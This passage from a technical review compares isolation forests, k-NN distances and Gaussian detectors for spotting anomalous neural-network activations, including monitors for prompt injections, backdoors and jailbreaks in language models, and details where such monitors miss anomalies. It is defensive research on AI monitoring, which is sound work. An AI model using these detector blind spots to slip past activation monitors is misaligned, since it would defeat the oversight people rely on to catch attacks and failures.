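The calculation above adds the new activation to the data before growing the trees. A monitor would normally grow them once, from the reference set, and then score new activations as they arrive. Zheng and colleagues cover this case in an appendix. A new point beyond the range of the reference set gets the depth of the outermost reference point, and a point between two neighbouring reference points gets a weighted average of their depths.

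| New activation | Expected depth, trees include it | Expected depth, trees grown on the ten trusted points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.26 | 3.15 |
| 3.05 | 4.76 | 3.94 |
| 6 | 1.81 | 3.08 |

The trusted points at −3.2 and 3.2 also have a depth of 3.08, and those at −2.8 and 2.8 have a depth of 3.15. A threshold that flags the activation at 6 also flags two of the ten trusted points, and one that flags the activation at 0 also flags four. An activation at 6,000 would get the same depth as the one at 6, because every cut lies within the range of the reference set and both activations are on the same side of every cut.

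The problem shrinks when the groups are larger, because a smaller share of the points lies at an edge. With 128 evenly spaced points in each group and no height limit, the outsiders at 0 and 6 have depths of about 6.5 and 6.4. Only the four points at the edges of the groups are as shallow, and all the others have depths above 7.4. A threshold that accepts 95% of normal activations could therefore flag both outsiders. The forest still cannot separate outsiders from edge points, so it works only if few normal activations lie at an edge.

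### How isolated must an anomaly be?

Zheng and colleagues also calculate how wide the gap around an anomaly must be for each detector to rank the anomaly above all normal points. Let $n_0$ be the number of normal points, and let $U$ and $L$ be the widest and narrowest gaps between neighbouring normal points, with ratio $\kappa=U/L$ and difference $\delta=U-L$. The k-NN score is the average distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours.

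| Anomaly | Gap needed by the forest | Gap needed by k-NN |
|---|---|---|
| One point beyond the end of the data | $U\kappa$ | $U+(k-1)\delta/2$ |
| One point in the middle | of order $\sqrt{n_0\kappa}$ | of order $k\delta$ |
| A cluster of $n_1$ points beyond the end | of order $n_1^2\kappa$ | of order $k\delta$, for a suitable $k$ |

The forest's thresholds depend only on the data, while those for k-NN also depend on $k$. The paper calls this the forest's greater parameter adaptability. A forest has no $k$ to choose, and its number of trees mainly affects precision and the amount of computation.

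But the forest's thresholds are much higher. The analysis assumes that $\kappa$ is at least $\sqrt{n+3}$, where $n$ is the number of points. That held for all but 13 of the 930,751 columns without repeated values in a large collection of public datasets. Under this assumption, with 256 points, a single anomaly beyond the end is certain to rank first only if its gap is at least 16 times as wide as the widest normal gap. For k-NN with $k=5$, three times the widest normal gap is always enough. The forest often succeeds with a smaller gap, since its threshold covers the least favourable arrangement of the normal points.

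The claim of adaptability also leaves out the sample size. In the analysis, every tree uses the whole dataset, but in practice each uses a small sample. A smaller sample contains fewer members of an anomalous cluster, and in the table the required gap grows with the square of that number. The sample size therefore affects which clusters the forest can detect, much as $k$ does for a k-NN detector.

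The researchers drew sets of 20 points from a uniform distribution and calculated the depth of each point. The forest marked points at the ends as anomalies even when they were not far from the others, and it marked a central point only when the gaps around it were wide. The researchers count the points at the ends as correct detections, but one could also call them false alarms, since all 20 points came from the same distribution.

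The formula describes an average over infinitely many trees. The guarantee for a finite forest is uninformative at the usual settings of 256 points and 100 trees, because the bound on the probability of an error larger than one cut exceeds 1. In tests on samples of 100 points, however, the error fell quickly as the forest grew from 100 to 1,000 trees.

These results do not automatically extend to data with more than one coordinate. In a two-dimensional example with four points, Zheng and colleagues find that one point has an expected depth of 491/288, whereas averaging its depths along the two coordinates gives 492/288. This rules out averaging, the simplest way to extend the formula. They suggest that no closed formula may exist in higher dimensions.

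### Thousands of coordinates

If an activation has 4,096 coordinates, a common size in language models, more than four fifths of them have no influence on its score. The activation passes through at most eight cuts in each of 100 trees, and each cut uses one coordinate, so at most 800 coordinates can affect the score. Because some are used more than once, the expected number of different coordinates is at most about 730.

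If an anomaly is extreme in only one coordinate, there is at least an 82% chance that no cut on its paths tests that coordinate. Even if one does, the anomaly may not stand out. In trees grown on trusted activations, a value far outside the normal range follows the same branches as a value at the edge of that range, and every normal activation is at the edge in some coordinates. A sample of 256 activations has 8,192 minima and maxima across the 4,096 coordinates, so each activation has the lowest or highest value in 32 coordinates on average.

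Noise in the other coordinates also makes such an anomaly harder to detect with a k-NN distance, as *High Dimensional Outlier Detection Survey* notes for distances in general. But the distance still grows with the size of the deviation, so a large enough deviation can be detected.

The forest can hardly detect a broken relationship between two coordinates. Suppose two coordinates are always nearly equal in normal activations, and an anomaly has a high value in one and a low value in the other. Because both values are within the normal range, a tree can detect the mismatch only if it splits on both coordinates along the same path. The chance of that is about three in a million for one tree and one in 3,000 for the whole forest. A Gaussian detector can easily find such an anomaly with its covariance matrix.

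An anomaly may also be spread thinly over the whole vector. Suppose all 4,096 coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the anomaly shifts each of them by 0.5. About 31% of normal values lie more than 0.5 above the mean, so a cut on a single coordinate barely separates the anomaly from normal activations. Averaging over many trees recovers part of the signal, but only from the coordinates the forest happens to test. Straight-line distance combines the shifts in all the coordinates, so the typical distance to a reference activation rises from 90.5 to 96.0. Among normal activations, that typical distance varies by only about 0.5.

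Liu and colleagues report that the forest works well in high-dimensional problems with many irrelevant attributes. Selecting coordinates before growing the trees can improve it on such problems, for example by choosing those with high kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. Anomalies in the data produce heavy tails in the coordinates where they stand out. But a trusted reference set contains no anomalies, so its kurtosis does little to show which coordinates a future failure will affect.

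### Other ways to cut

Several variants replace the cut on a single coordinate. *On Detecting Clustered Anomalies Using SCiForest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2010) proposed cuts that combine a few coordinates. SCiForest tries several random combinations and keeps the cut that best divides the sample into two compact groups. A single cut on a suitable combination can reveal a mismatch between two coordinates. But 4,096 coordinates form over eight million pairs, so a few random attempts will rarely include the right one.

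The Extended Isolation Forest, by Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner, cuts the data at random angles. Cutting on single coordinates produces bands parallel to the axes where empty regions look more normal than they should. Random angles remove these bands but don't solve the problem of high dimension. If an anomaly shifts a 4,096-dimensional activation by a total distance of 32, the root-mean-square shift is 32/√4,096 = 0.5 along either a random coordinate or a random direction. Angled cuts use every coordinate, so they don't depend on choosing one with a large shift, but the average cut is no better at detecting the anomaly.

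Deep Isolation Forest, by Xu and colleagues, passes the data through many neural networks with random weights and grows trees on their outputs. A straight cut through a network's output corresponds to a curved boundary in the original space, so the trees can separate shapes that straight cuts would handle poorly. Even if this helps with raw data, it may not help with activations, which have already passed through a trained network.

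*PIDForest*, by Gopalan, Sharan and Wieder, addresses the weakness in the middle of the data more directly. It scores a point by the lowest density of any axis-parallel box that contains the point. On a line, the boxes are intervals. The activation at 0 is alone in an interval 5.6 long, and the one at 6 is alone in an interval 2.8 long if the data end there. PIDForest therefore ranks the activation at 0 as more anomalous, whereas an isolation forest ranks the one at 6 as more anomalous.

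*Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (2024), a survey by Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, lists a distance-based method, iNNE, among the extensions of the isolation forest. iNNE draws a ball around each sampled point, extending to that point's nearest neighbour in the sample, and gives the highest score to a new point that no ball covers. Because it measures distances over all coordinates, it can add up small shifts, as a k-NN detector does.

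*Isolation-Based Outlier Detection* (Cortes, 2024) documents a software package that an operator can use to compare the original isolation forest, SCiForest and the Extended Isolation Forest on the same activations.

### Tests on image classifiers

Liu and colleagues found that, on tabular data, isolation forests compared favourably with LOF and with ORCA, a distance-based detector, in both AUROC and processing time, especially on large datasets. Each column in a table usually has its own meaning, such as the size of a payment, and an anomaly may be extreme in one or two columns. But a neural network can spread a feature over many coordinates, which makes cuts on single coordinates less suitable.

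Sun and colleagues included an isolation forest in their comparison on the contrastively trained CIFAR-10 network. All the detectors scored the same activations, and the figures are averages over the OOD datasets.

| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN distance | 11.1% | 0.979 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 37.3% | 0.831 |
| LOF | 40.1% | 0.935 |
| One-class support vector machine | 52.3% | 0.652 |
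| Isolation forest | 65.5% | 0.770 |
| LODA (an ensemble of histogram-based detectors) | 76.4% | 0.626 |

At the 95% threshold, the forest missed almost two thirds of the anomalies, about six times as many as the k-NN distance did. It used 100 trees, samples of 256 and all 512 coordinates.

The number of cuts is probably not the main problem, because 800 random choices would cover about four fifths of the 512 coordinates. Central anomalies are another possible explanation. Contrastive training makes the classes compact, so an unfamiliar image can end up between the groups, where a forest grown on normal images gives it about the same score as the edge of a group. The PCA detector did considerably better than the forest, which suggests a further explanation. It detects large values along directions in which the reference set hardly varies. These directions can run across many coordinates,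 and cuts on single coordinates would not follow them. Sun and colleagues tested neither explanation, and they report only one setting of the forest.

### Tests on language models

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) used an isolation forest to detect prompt injections, in which text from an attacker tells a language model to ignore its instructions. The researchers gave Pythia 12B, an open language model, nine sets of multiple-choice questions. In half the cases, they added a sentence telling the model to print a particular wrong answer.

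The tuned lens is a set of small trained translators, one per layer, that convert a hidden state into the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. The researchers used it to record the log-probability of each possible answer at every layer. They grew the forest on these numbers rather than on the hidden states themselves, using only normal prompts. For questions with two possible answers, the forest received one number per layer instead of thousands. As a baseline, they applied a variant of the Mahalanobis distance to the full hidden state at the middle layer.

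On five of the nine tasks, the forest reached an AUROC between 0.98 and 1.00, and the Gaussian baseline reached 1.00. The remaining four were harder:

| Task | Accuracy, normal → injected | Isolation forest | Gaussian baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 72.8% → 31.7% | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.5% → 24.7% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MC TACO | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1 score) | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 95.5% → 62.6% | 0.62 | 0.75 |

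The forest clearly beat the Gaussian baseline on one task and clearly lost on three. LOF, run on the same features, did at least as well as the forest on eight of the nine tasks. But the forest beat LOF on six tasks when the researchers replaced the tuned lens with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to each hidden state without training a translator.

On ARC-Easy, the injection cut the model's accuracy by more than half, yet the forest could barely distinguish injected prompts from normal ones. The near-perfect results on other tasks came from an easy test, since every attack used the same sentence apart from the wrong answer. The baseline could detect that sentence in the hidden state whether or not the model obeyed it. A forest given only predictions has to rely more on the effect of the attack.

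Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption*, grew isolation forests on features from hidden states. They converted readings from servers, pumps and water systems into inputs for four language models, with one token per time step. They then used PCA to reduce the number of coordinates in the processed tokens and grew a forest on the result. The anomalies were faults and attacks in the monitored systems, so the study tests whether a language model makes unusual data easier to isolate, not whether the model itself is behaving unusually.

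Averaged over the four datasets and all input window lengths, AUROC ranged from 0.56 for Phi-3 to 0.61 for the smallest Qwen2 model. On one water system, every model scored below 0.5, worse than chance. These results are weak even though the forest had the advantage of being grown on the test data, which included the anomalies it was meant to isolate.

They also ran the same models with random weights. The averages were about 0.60 for all four, higher than for the trained versions of GPT-2, Mistral and Phi-3, so language training contributed little that the forest could use. The forest still did better on the random networks' activations than on the unprocessed tokens, or on the outputs of a random linear map or a small random network of a simpler type. This fits the idea behind Deep Isolation Forest, that random nonlinear transformations can make anomalies easier to isolate.

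PCA limits what the study can show about hidden states. It keeps the directions in which the data vary most, which reduces the problem of too many coordinates. But it discards directions in which normal activations hardly vary, and an anomaly may show up only in those directions.

Neither study grew a forest on raw hidden states to detect backdoors, jailbreaks or hallucinations, and there appears to be little direct evidence on those uses. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) gives some reason to think that hidden states contain the information needed to detect them. It compared 400 pairs of normal and abnormal examples for each problem, using hidden states from the last block of a language model. In two-dimensional plots, the abnormal examples generally occupied different regions from the normal ones. The plots were made with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep close neighbours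 in the original space close together in the plot. Because t-SNE uses distances over all the coordinates, an isolation forest that cuts on one coordinate at a time may miss a separation that is obvious in such a plot.

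## How much does feature normalization change the scores?

Researchers usually rescale activations before scoring them. This step can decide whether a k-NN detector works at all, while a Gaussian detector or an isolation forest may rank inputs the same way with or without it. Three operations are common:

- L2 normalization replaces $z$ by $z/\lVert z\rVert$, as in the k-NN algorithm, and so keeps only its direction. It needs no reference set.
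- Standardization replaces each coordinate $z_j$ by $(z_j-\mu_j)/\sigma_j$, where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are that coordinate's mean and standard deviation over the reference set. Every coordinate then varies equally.
- Whitening also removes correlations between coordinates. It multiplies $z-\mu$ by a matrix $W$ chosen so that $W\Sigma W^\top$ is the identity matrix, for example $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. The reference set then varies equally in every direction.

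*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) also applies what it calls z-score normalization, but it takes the mean and standard deviation over the tokens of a single response. This would erase an anomaly that raised a coordinate by the same amount throughout the response, while standardizing over a reference set would preserve it.

### Changes that leave a score alone

A Gaussian detector gives the same scores after any invertible linear map, provided that one fits it again afterwards. Suppose every activation $z$ becomes $Az+b$. The mean becomes $A\mu+b$ and the covariance matrix becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$, so the squared distance is

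$$(z-\mu)^\top A^\top\,(A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}A\,(z-\mu)=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

Standardization and whitening are both maps of this kind, so neither changes the score. But this holds only if the score uses the full covariance matrix, which is invertible only if the reference set holds more activations than there are coordinates. With a smaller set, one can keep only the variances, which makes the score sensitive to rotation, or add a constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$, which makes it sensitive to scale.

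Subtracting the mean doesn't change a k-NN detector's scores, because the mean cancels when one activation is subtracted from another. Rotation also preserves all distances, and multiplying every coordinate by the same number preserves the ranking of distances. Rescaling a single coordinate can change the ranking, because it changes how much that coordinate contributes to each distance.

The isolation forest has the opposite pattern. If one multiplies a coordinate by 1,000, all its gaps grow by the same factor, so a random cut lands in each gap with the same probability as before. The algorithm also picks every coordinate equally often, whatever its scale. Rotation does change the scores, because the cuts then run in different directions through the data. (The Extended Isolation Forest, with its angled cuts, loses the indifference to scale: a coordinate with a large spread dominates the weighted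 sums on which it cuts.)

L2 normalization affects all three detectors, because it divides each activation by a different number and so isn't a linear map.

| Operation | Gaussian, full covariance, refitted | k-NN ranking | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the mean | same | same | same |
| Multiplying everything by one number | same | same | same |
| Standardization | same | changes | same |
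| Rotation | same | same | changes |
| Whitening | same | changes | changes |
| L2 normalization | changes | changes | changes |

Standardizing before growing an ordinary isolation forest is therefore pointless. Whitening is more complicated because many matrices $W$ satisfy its definition, and they differ by a rotation. A k-NN detector gives the same result with all of them, but a forest doesn't.

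### Vector length on ImageNet

Sun and colleagues tested their k-NN detector with and without L2 normalization on the contrastively trained ImageNet network. Normalization lowered FPR95 by 61.05 points to 38.47%, which implies about 99.5% without it. A detector with random scores would miss 95% of anomalies at this threshold, so the unnormalized distance did worse than chance.

The cause lies in the lengths of the vectors. Normal images tended to produce longer activations than OOD images did, a pattern that the researchers note others had also observed. For two activations of lengths $a$ and $b$ at an angle $\theta$, the squared distance is

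$$a^2+b^2-2ab\cos\theta .$$

Suppose the reference activations have length 10. A normal activation of the same length, at an angle of 60° to its nearest neighbour, is a distance of 10 from it. An anomaly of length 5, at 70° to its nearest neighbour, is only 9.5 away, so it gets a lower anomaly score even though its direction is more unusual. After L2 normalization the distances are 1.00 and 1.15, so the anomaly gets the higher score.

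Short vectors were a sign of an anomaly in this experiment, but the raw distance gave them lower anomaly scores, so removing length through normalization helped. A detector could in principle still use length by scoring it separately. Müller and Hein found that L2 normalization also helps the Gaussian detector on many image models.

In other cases, removing length would make detection worse. If an anomaly points in the same direction as a reference activation of length 10 but has length 30, their distance is 20 before L2 normalization and 0 afterwards. An operator who doesn't know whether a future failure will increase or decrease the length could run the k-NN detector on directions and use a second score to flag unusually short or long activations.

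Sun and colleagues improved their detector further with activation rectification, which caps very high activation values. FPR95 fell from 38.47% to 26.45%. They explain that OOD images can produce excessive values in some coordinates. The improvement is a little surprising, because those values are themselves a sign of something unusual, and the experiment doesn't isolate the reason for it. But the result shows that L2 normalization hadn't solved every problem of scale, even on an image classifier.

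### A few very large coordinates in transformers

The problem is more extreme in language models. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind the k-NN detector, found that a few values in a hidden state can be thousands of times larger than the rest. In one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median size was 0.2. Such values always appeared in the same two of the model's 4,096 coordinates, and only at the starting token and the first full stop or line break. They appeared suddenly in an early layer, stayed almost constant through the middle of the network and shrank in the last few layers.

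A large coordinate affects k-NN distances only if it varies, because a constant value cancels. Across 100 texts, Sun, Chen and colleagues measured standard deviations of 141 and 83 for the two large coordinates of LLaMA2-7B, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 for three more ordinary values. If the other 4,094 coordinates vary about as much as those three, the two large ones supply between 95% and 99% of the expected squared distance between two activations. In LLaMA2-13B, the two standard deviations were 14.6 and 8.0, and by the same calculation their share is about a tenth.

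This variation seems to contribute little to the model's accuracy, although it is the only part of a massive activation that affects a k-NN distance. Setting four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero cut its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%, but replacing them with their average values left accuracy unchanged.

L2 normalization might remove some of the fluctuation. In LLaMA2-7B, both large coordinates have a standard deviation of about 5.5% of their mean, which is consistent with their growing and shrinking together. If they do, the vector mainly changes in length, and L2 normalization cancels that change. The study doesn't report whether they vary together.

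In some older models, L2 normalization clearly does not stop a single coordinate from dominating nearest-neighbour distances. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which have 768 coordinates per layer. Their results apply to L2-normalized vectors because the squared distance between two such vectors is $2-2\cos\theta$, so distance and cosine similarity give the same nearest neighbours. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Without the coordinate that contributed most to the similarities in that layer, the remaining 767 explained only 3% of the variation in the original similarities. The researchers reached similar conclusions for ordinary straight-line distance.

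They call such coordinates rogue dimensions. The values of these coordinates depended strongly on whether a token was a full stop or was at the start of the text, so a k-NN detector could end up sorting tokens by punctuation and position. Setting the dominant coordinates in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet to zero barely changed the model's predictions.

Timkey and van Schijndel then tried several corrections and checked whether cosine similarities between words agreed better with human ratings. Standardization worked best, improving agreement everywhere except in the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue coordinates also varied a lot. Agreement with human ratings is a different test from anomaly detection, but the improvement shows that a few large coordinates had hidden useful structure in the others.

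The effect of massive activations on a detector depends on which tokens it scores. Scoring only the last token of a prompt avoids the massive activations at the start, but may include others if the prompt ends in a full stop or a line break. Averaging over all tokens includes those at the start too. In LLaMA2-13B, a value of about −1,278 at the starting token contributes −25.6 to the average over a 50-token prompt and −12.8 over a 100-token prompt. A k-NN detector that used such averages would therefore partly measure prompt length.

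### One large coordinate among 4,096

Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100, the other 4,095 have a standard deviation of 1, and all vary independently with a Gaussian distribution. The expected squared distance between two reference activations is twice the sum of the variances:

$$2\,(100^2+4{,}095)=28{,}190 .$$

The large coordinate supplies 10,000/14,095, or about 71% of it. Now suppose an anomaly shifts ten of the ordinary coordinates by 5 each. This adds $10\times5^2=250$ to its expected squared distance from a reference activation. To see whether 250 is a lot, one has to compare it with the usual variation. The squared difference in a coordinate with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a variance of $8\sigma^4$, so the standard deviation of the total is

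$$\sqrt{8\,(100^4+4{,}095)}\approx 28{,}285 .$$

| Squared distance | Expected value | Standard deviation | Effect of the anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two activations, raw | 28,190 | 28,285 | 0.01 standard deviations |
| Between two activations, standardized | 8,192 | 181 | 1.4 standard deviations |
| From the mean, Mahalanobis | 4,096 | 91 | 2.8 standard deviations |

Standardization makes the anomaly over 150 times as prominent. The Mahalanobis distance does better still, because it compares the activation with a fixed mean rather than another varying activation. L2 normalization alone wouldn't help much, because when the large coordinate is 100, it accounts for about 70% of the vector's squared length and so largely determines its direction too.

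These figures describe a random pair of activations, but a k-NN detector uses the nearest neighbours, which can have similar values in the large coordinate. For an activation near the mean, about 8% of the reference set lies within 10 units of it in that coordinate, where the mismatch adds no more than 100 to the squared distance. That is 4,000 activations in a reference set of 50,000, but only 16 in a set of 200. If there were five such coordinates, the expected number of activations within 10 units in all five would be less than one, even in the set of 50,000. The harm from large coordinates therefore grows quickly with their number and is worst with a small reference set.

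Standardization can also make detection worse. An anomaly that moved the large coordinate by 500 would be obvious in the raw distances, but after standardization it would add only 25 to the squared distance, a tenth of what the other anomaly adds. If a coordinate hardly varies in the reference set, standardization magnifies even small, harmless changes in it, which can cause false alarms. An unrepresentative reference set makes these false alarms more likely.

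### The model's own normalization

Massive activations survive in language models even though these models contain normalization layers. The reason is that the layers normalize only a copy. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, who examined six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, set out the usual arrangement. Before each attention or feed-forward step, the model applies RMSNorm to the residual stream $x$:

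$$n_j=\frac{w_j\,x_j}{\text{RMS}(x)},\qquad \text{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_j x_j^2+\epsilon},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates, $w_j$ is a learned weight for each one and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The step reads the normalized copy $n$, and the model adds its output to the original $x$, which keeps its large values.

RMSNorm is L2 normalization apart from the learned weights and a constant factor, so doubling the length of $x$ would barely change the next step's output. This is an argument for using L2 normalization in a detector, since it removes a difference that barely affects that output. But length still has an effect, because the model adds each later layer's output to $x$, and this changes the direction of a longer $x$ less.

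The weights $w_j$ are a reason to score the normalized copy instead of the residual stream, because they rescale each coordinate as the model does before using it. Neither L2 normalization nor standardization reproduces this rescaling. The difference is large at a token with massive activations. With the average values for LLaMA2-7B, $\text{RMS}(x)$ is about 46, so an ordinary value of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.01 before the weights apply. Standardization would restore such coordinates to full size, although the next step hardly uses them at that token.

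Even in the normalized copy, however, a coordinate's size is a poor guide to its importance. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, Mao and colleagues traced massive activations of about 400 to a single coordinate in the input of one feed-forward step. At the affected token, its value was 8.8, while all the others were below 2 in size. When they fed random vectors into that step, massive activations appeared if this coordinate had the largest value, but not if either of two other coordinates did. A distance does not account for such an effect from one coordinate out of 2,048.

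Software that returns the hidden states of every layer may apply the model's final normalization to the last one but leave the others unnormalized. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that its earlier version normalized the last hidden state a second time for this reason. Predictions reconstructed from the result matched the model's top prediction in 16% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 96% to 100% after the correction. A detector that treats all layers alike could make the same mistake without any visible sign.

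### Ablations on language models

There is little direct evidence about how normalization affects language-model detectors. *LLM Microscope* (2025) trained classifiers on hidden states with and without standardization, and they performed almost identically. This result doesn't carry over to k-NN distances, because a trained classifier can compensate for scale by giving a large coordinate a small weight, while a k-NN distance has no weights to adjust.

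*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a detector for backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections that has standardization built in. For the last token of the prompt, the detector subtracts each layer's hidden state from the next layer's and standardizes every coordinate of the difference using 200 clean examples. The score for a layer is the length of the standardized vector. This is a Mahalanobis distance that uses the variances and ignores the covariances, which is suitable here because 200 examples are far too few to estimate a full covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates.

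They say they standardize because the most telling anomalies appear in coordinates that vary little on clean inputs. The detector did well on two of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, missing fewer than 1% of backdoor attacks on average with a false-alarm rate of about 15%. These results fit their explanation, but they are for the whole detector, so they don't show how much standardization contributed. Subtracting neighbouring layers' activations may account for part of the benefit, because it cancels any massive activation that stays constant from one layer to the next.

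Min and colleagues also compared 16 possible signals on Llama-3-8B, including vector length and cosine similarity. The difference between layers separated clean from triggered inputs better than length or any other signal. The detector had to normalize the scores once more before combining them, because their typical size differs from layer to layer. Otherwise, the layer with the largest scores would dominate the total, just as a rogue coordinate dominates a distance.

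*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) uses a nearest-neighbour classifier that compares a prompt with labelled examples of attacks and harmless prompts. It measures cosine similarity, which amounts to L2 normalization, and describes no standardization. The paper also compares results with and without first using PCA to reduce the number of coordinates. PCA normally subtracts the mean, which changes the point from which the angles are measured. For all three models, the best settings on validation data used PCA for text but not for images. PCA also discards coordinates, so the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of subtracting the mean.

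None of these studies compares k-NN distances on the same hidden states with and without standardization. An operator can do part of this comparison using only normal activations, by calculating how much each coordinate contributes to the squared distances between them and their nearest neighbours. If a few coordinates out of thousands contribute most of the total, the detector is in effect measuring only those.

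## When does dropping the Gaussian assumption help?

On image classifiers, much of the benefit first credited to dropping the Gaussian assumption seems to have come from L2 normalization. Sun and colleagues reported in 2022 that k-NN distance with L2 normalization beat the Gaussian detector without it by a wide margin. Müller and Hein found in 2025 that the Gaussian detector usually does better than k-NN when both use L2 normalization.

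### The 2022 case for k-NN

Sun and colleagues used the Henze-Zirkler test to check whether each class's activations were Gaussian. The test measures how far a sample departs from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, and rejects the Gaussian assumption if fewer than 5% of truly Gaussian samples would depart at least that far. It rejected the assumption for every class.

The rejection is not surprising. In a ResNet, each coordinate just before the class scores is an average of non-negative numbers, whereas a Gaussian always allows some negative values. The test also doesn't show whether the departure is large enough to harm a detector. The detection results are better evidence, and k-NN had the lower average FPR95 on every network:

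| Classifier | Training | Gaussian | k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ordinary | 87.43% | 54.68% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | contrastive | 63.24% | 38.47% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | ordinary | 63.18% | 38.02% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ordinary | 37.94% | 29.15% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | contrastive | 16.52% | 11.07% |

The Gaussian detector for the contrastive networks was SSD+, from *SSD* (2021) by Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal. Sun and colleagues attribute its weak result on ImageNet to the 1,000 classes and more complex data, which they say make it less plausible that each class is Gaussian.

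The averages for CIFAR-10 hide a more mixed result. On the network with ordinary training, the Gaussian detector won on three of the five OOD datasets:

| Anomalies | Gaussian | k-NN |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 9.24% | 27.97% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 6.02% | 24.68% |
| Textures | 23.21% | 26.74% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 67.73% | 18.50% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 83.50% | 47.84% |

The reference activations were the same in all five tests, so a poor Gaussian fit harms detection only when the anomalies fall where the fit is wrong. A failed normality test isn't enough to predict where that will be.

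On ImageNet with ordinary training, the Gaussian detector accepted between 97% and 98.5% of the plant and scene images as normal, which is worse than chance. It therefore ranked many of these anomalies as more normal than ordinary images.

### Lengths that vary too much

Müller and Hein trace such failures to the lengths of the activation vectors. They start with a lemma about how much these lengths should vary if the activations are Gaussian. Let $z$ have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, let $\lambda_i$ be the variances along the principal directions of $\Sigma$, and let $\mu_i$ be the components of the mean along those directions. Then

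$$E\lVert z\rVert^2=\sum_i\lambda_i+\lVert\mu\rVert^2,\qquad \text{Var}\,\lVert z\rVert^2=\sum_i\left(2\lambda_i^2+4\mu_i^2\lambda_i\right).$$

Chebyshev's inequality then limits how often the squared length can be far from its expected value:

$$P\left(\Big|\lVert z\rVert^2-E\lVert z\rVert^2\Big|\ge\epsilon\right)\le\frac{\text{Var}\,\lVert z\rVert^2}{\epsilon^2}.$$

For example, suppose an activation has 1,024 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean vector has length 32. The activation's expected squared length is 2,048, with a standard deviation of about 78, so its length is about 45 and typically varies by only 2%.

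Lengths can vary more than this if a few directions hold most of the variance, so a wide spread doesn't by itself rule out a Gaussian. Müller and Hein accounted for this by sampling from the Gaussians that the detector had fitted to SwinV2-B. The samples hardly varied in length, while the real activations varied much more, both within and between classes.

On SwinV2-B, short activations received low anomaly scores whether they were normal or not. To test the effect of length, Müller and Hein multiplied the activations of all the anomalies by the same factor and left the normal ones unchanged. The detector caught every anomaly when the factor was 2, but none when it was about 0.5 or when they shrank the anomalies to the zero vector.

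The zero vector can look normal because normal high-dimensional activations are far from their class means. With 1,024 coordinates, the squared Mahalanobis distance from a reference activation to its own class mean averages 1,024. The squared distance from the zero vector to the mean of class $c$ is $\mu_c^\top\Sigma_w^{-1}\mu_c$. If this distance is well below 1,024 for even one class, the zero vector gets a lower anomaly score than most normal activations.

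This also helps explain why Gaussian detectors miss some very simple images. A black or single-coloured image often produces small activations. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with synthetic images of this kind and counted a test as failed if at least 10% of the images passed as normal. The detector on SwinV2-B failed ten tests without L2 normalization and none with it.

### Heavy tails and unequal classes

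Müller and Hein also checked the two assumptions behind the class-wise score, that each class is Gaussian and that all classes share the same covariance. They used quantile plots to check the first. They subtracted the class mean from each activation, measured the result along one direction and divided by the standard deviation. They then plotted the sorted values against those expected from a Gaussian. Gaussian data would give a straight diagonal line.

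For SwinV2-B and another transformer, DeiT3-B, the ends of the plots bent away from the diagonal, showing that extreme values were more common than in a Gaussian. Uneven vector lengths would produce this pattern. For example, if half the values come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and half from one with standard deviation 2, the mixture has over three times as many values beyond three standard deviations as a single Gaussian. L2 normalization brought the plots closer to the diagonal.

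However, the plots combine activations from all classes. The combined data could have heavy tails even if every class were Gaussian, because some classes may be more spread out than others. The plots therefore can't distinguish a failure of the first assumption from a failure of the second. Sun and colleagues ran the Henze-Zirkler test on one class at a time, so it doesn't have this problem.

For the shared covariance, Müller and Hein calculated how far the variance of each class differs from the shared one. If $\Sigma_c$ is the covariance of class $c$, let

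$$A_c=\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,(\Sigma_c-\Sigma_w)\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2}.$$

For a direction $u$ of length 1 in the whitened space, $u^\top A_c u$ is the relative difference between the two variances. It is 0.5 if the variance of the class is 50% higher than the shared variance. Squaring this and averaging over all directions gives

$$E_u\!\left[(u^\top A_c u)^2\right]=\frac{2\,\text{tr}(A_c^2)+\text{tr}(A_c)^2}{d(d+2)},$$

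which they then averaged over the classes. A value of 0.25 corresponds to a typical difference of 50%.

| Model | Before L2 normalization | After |
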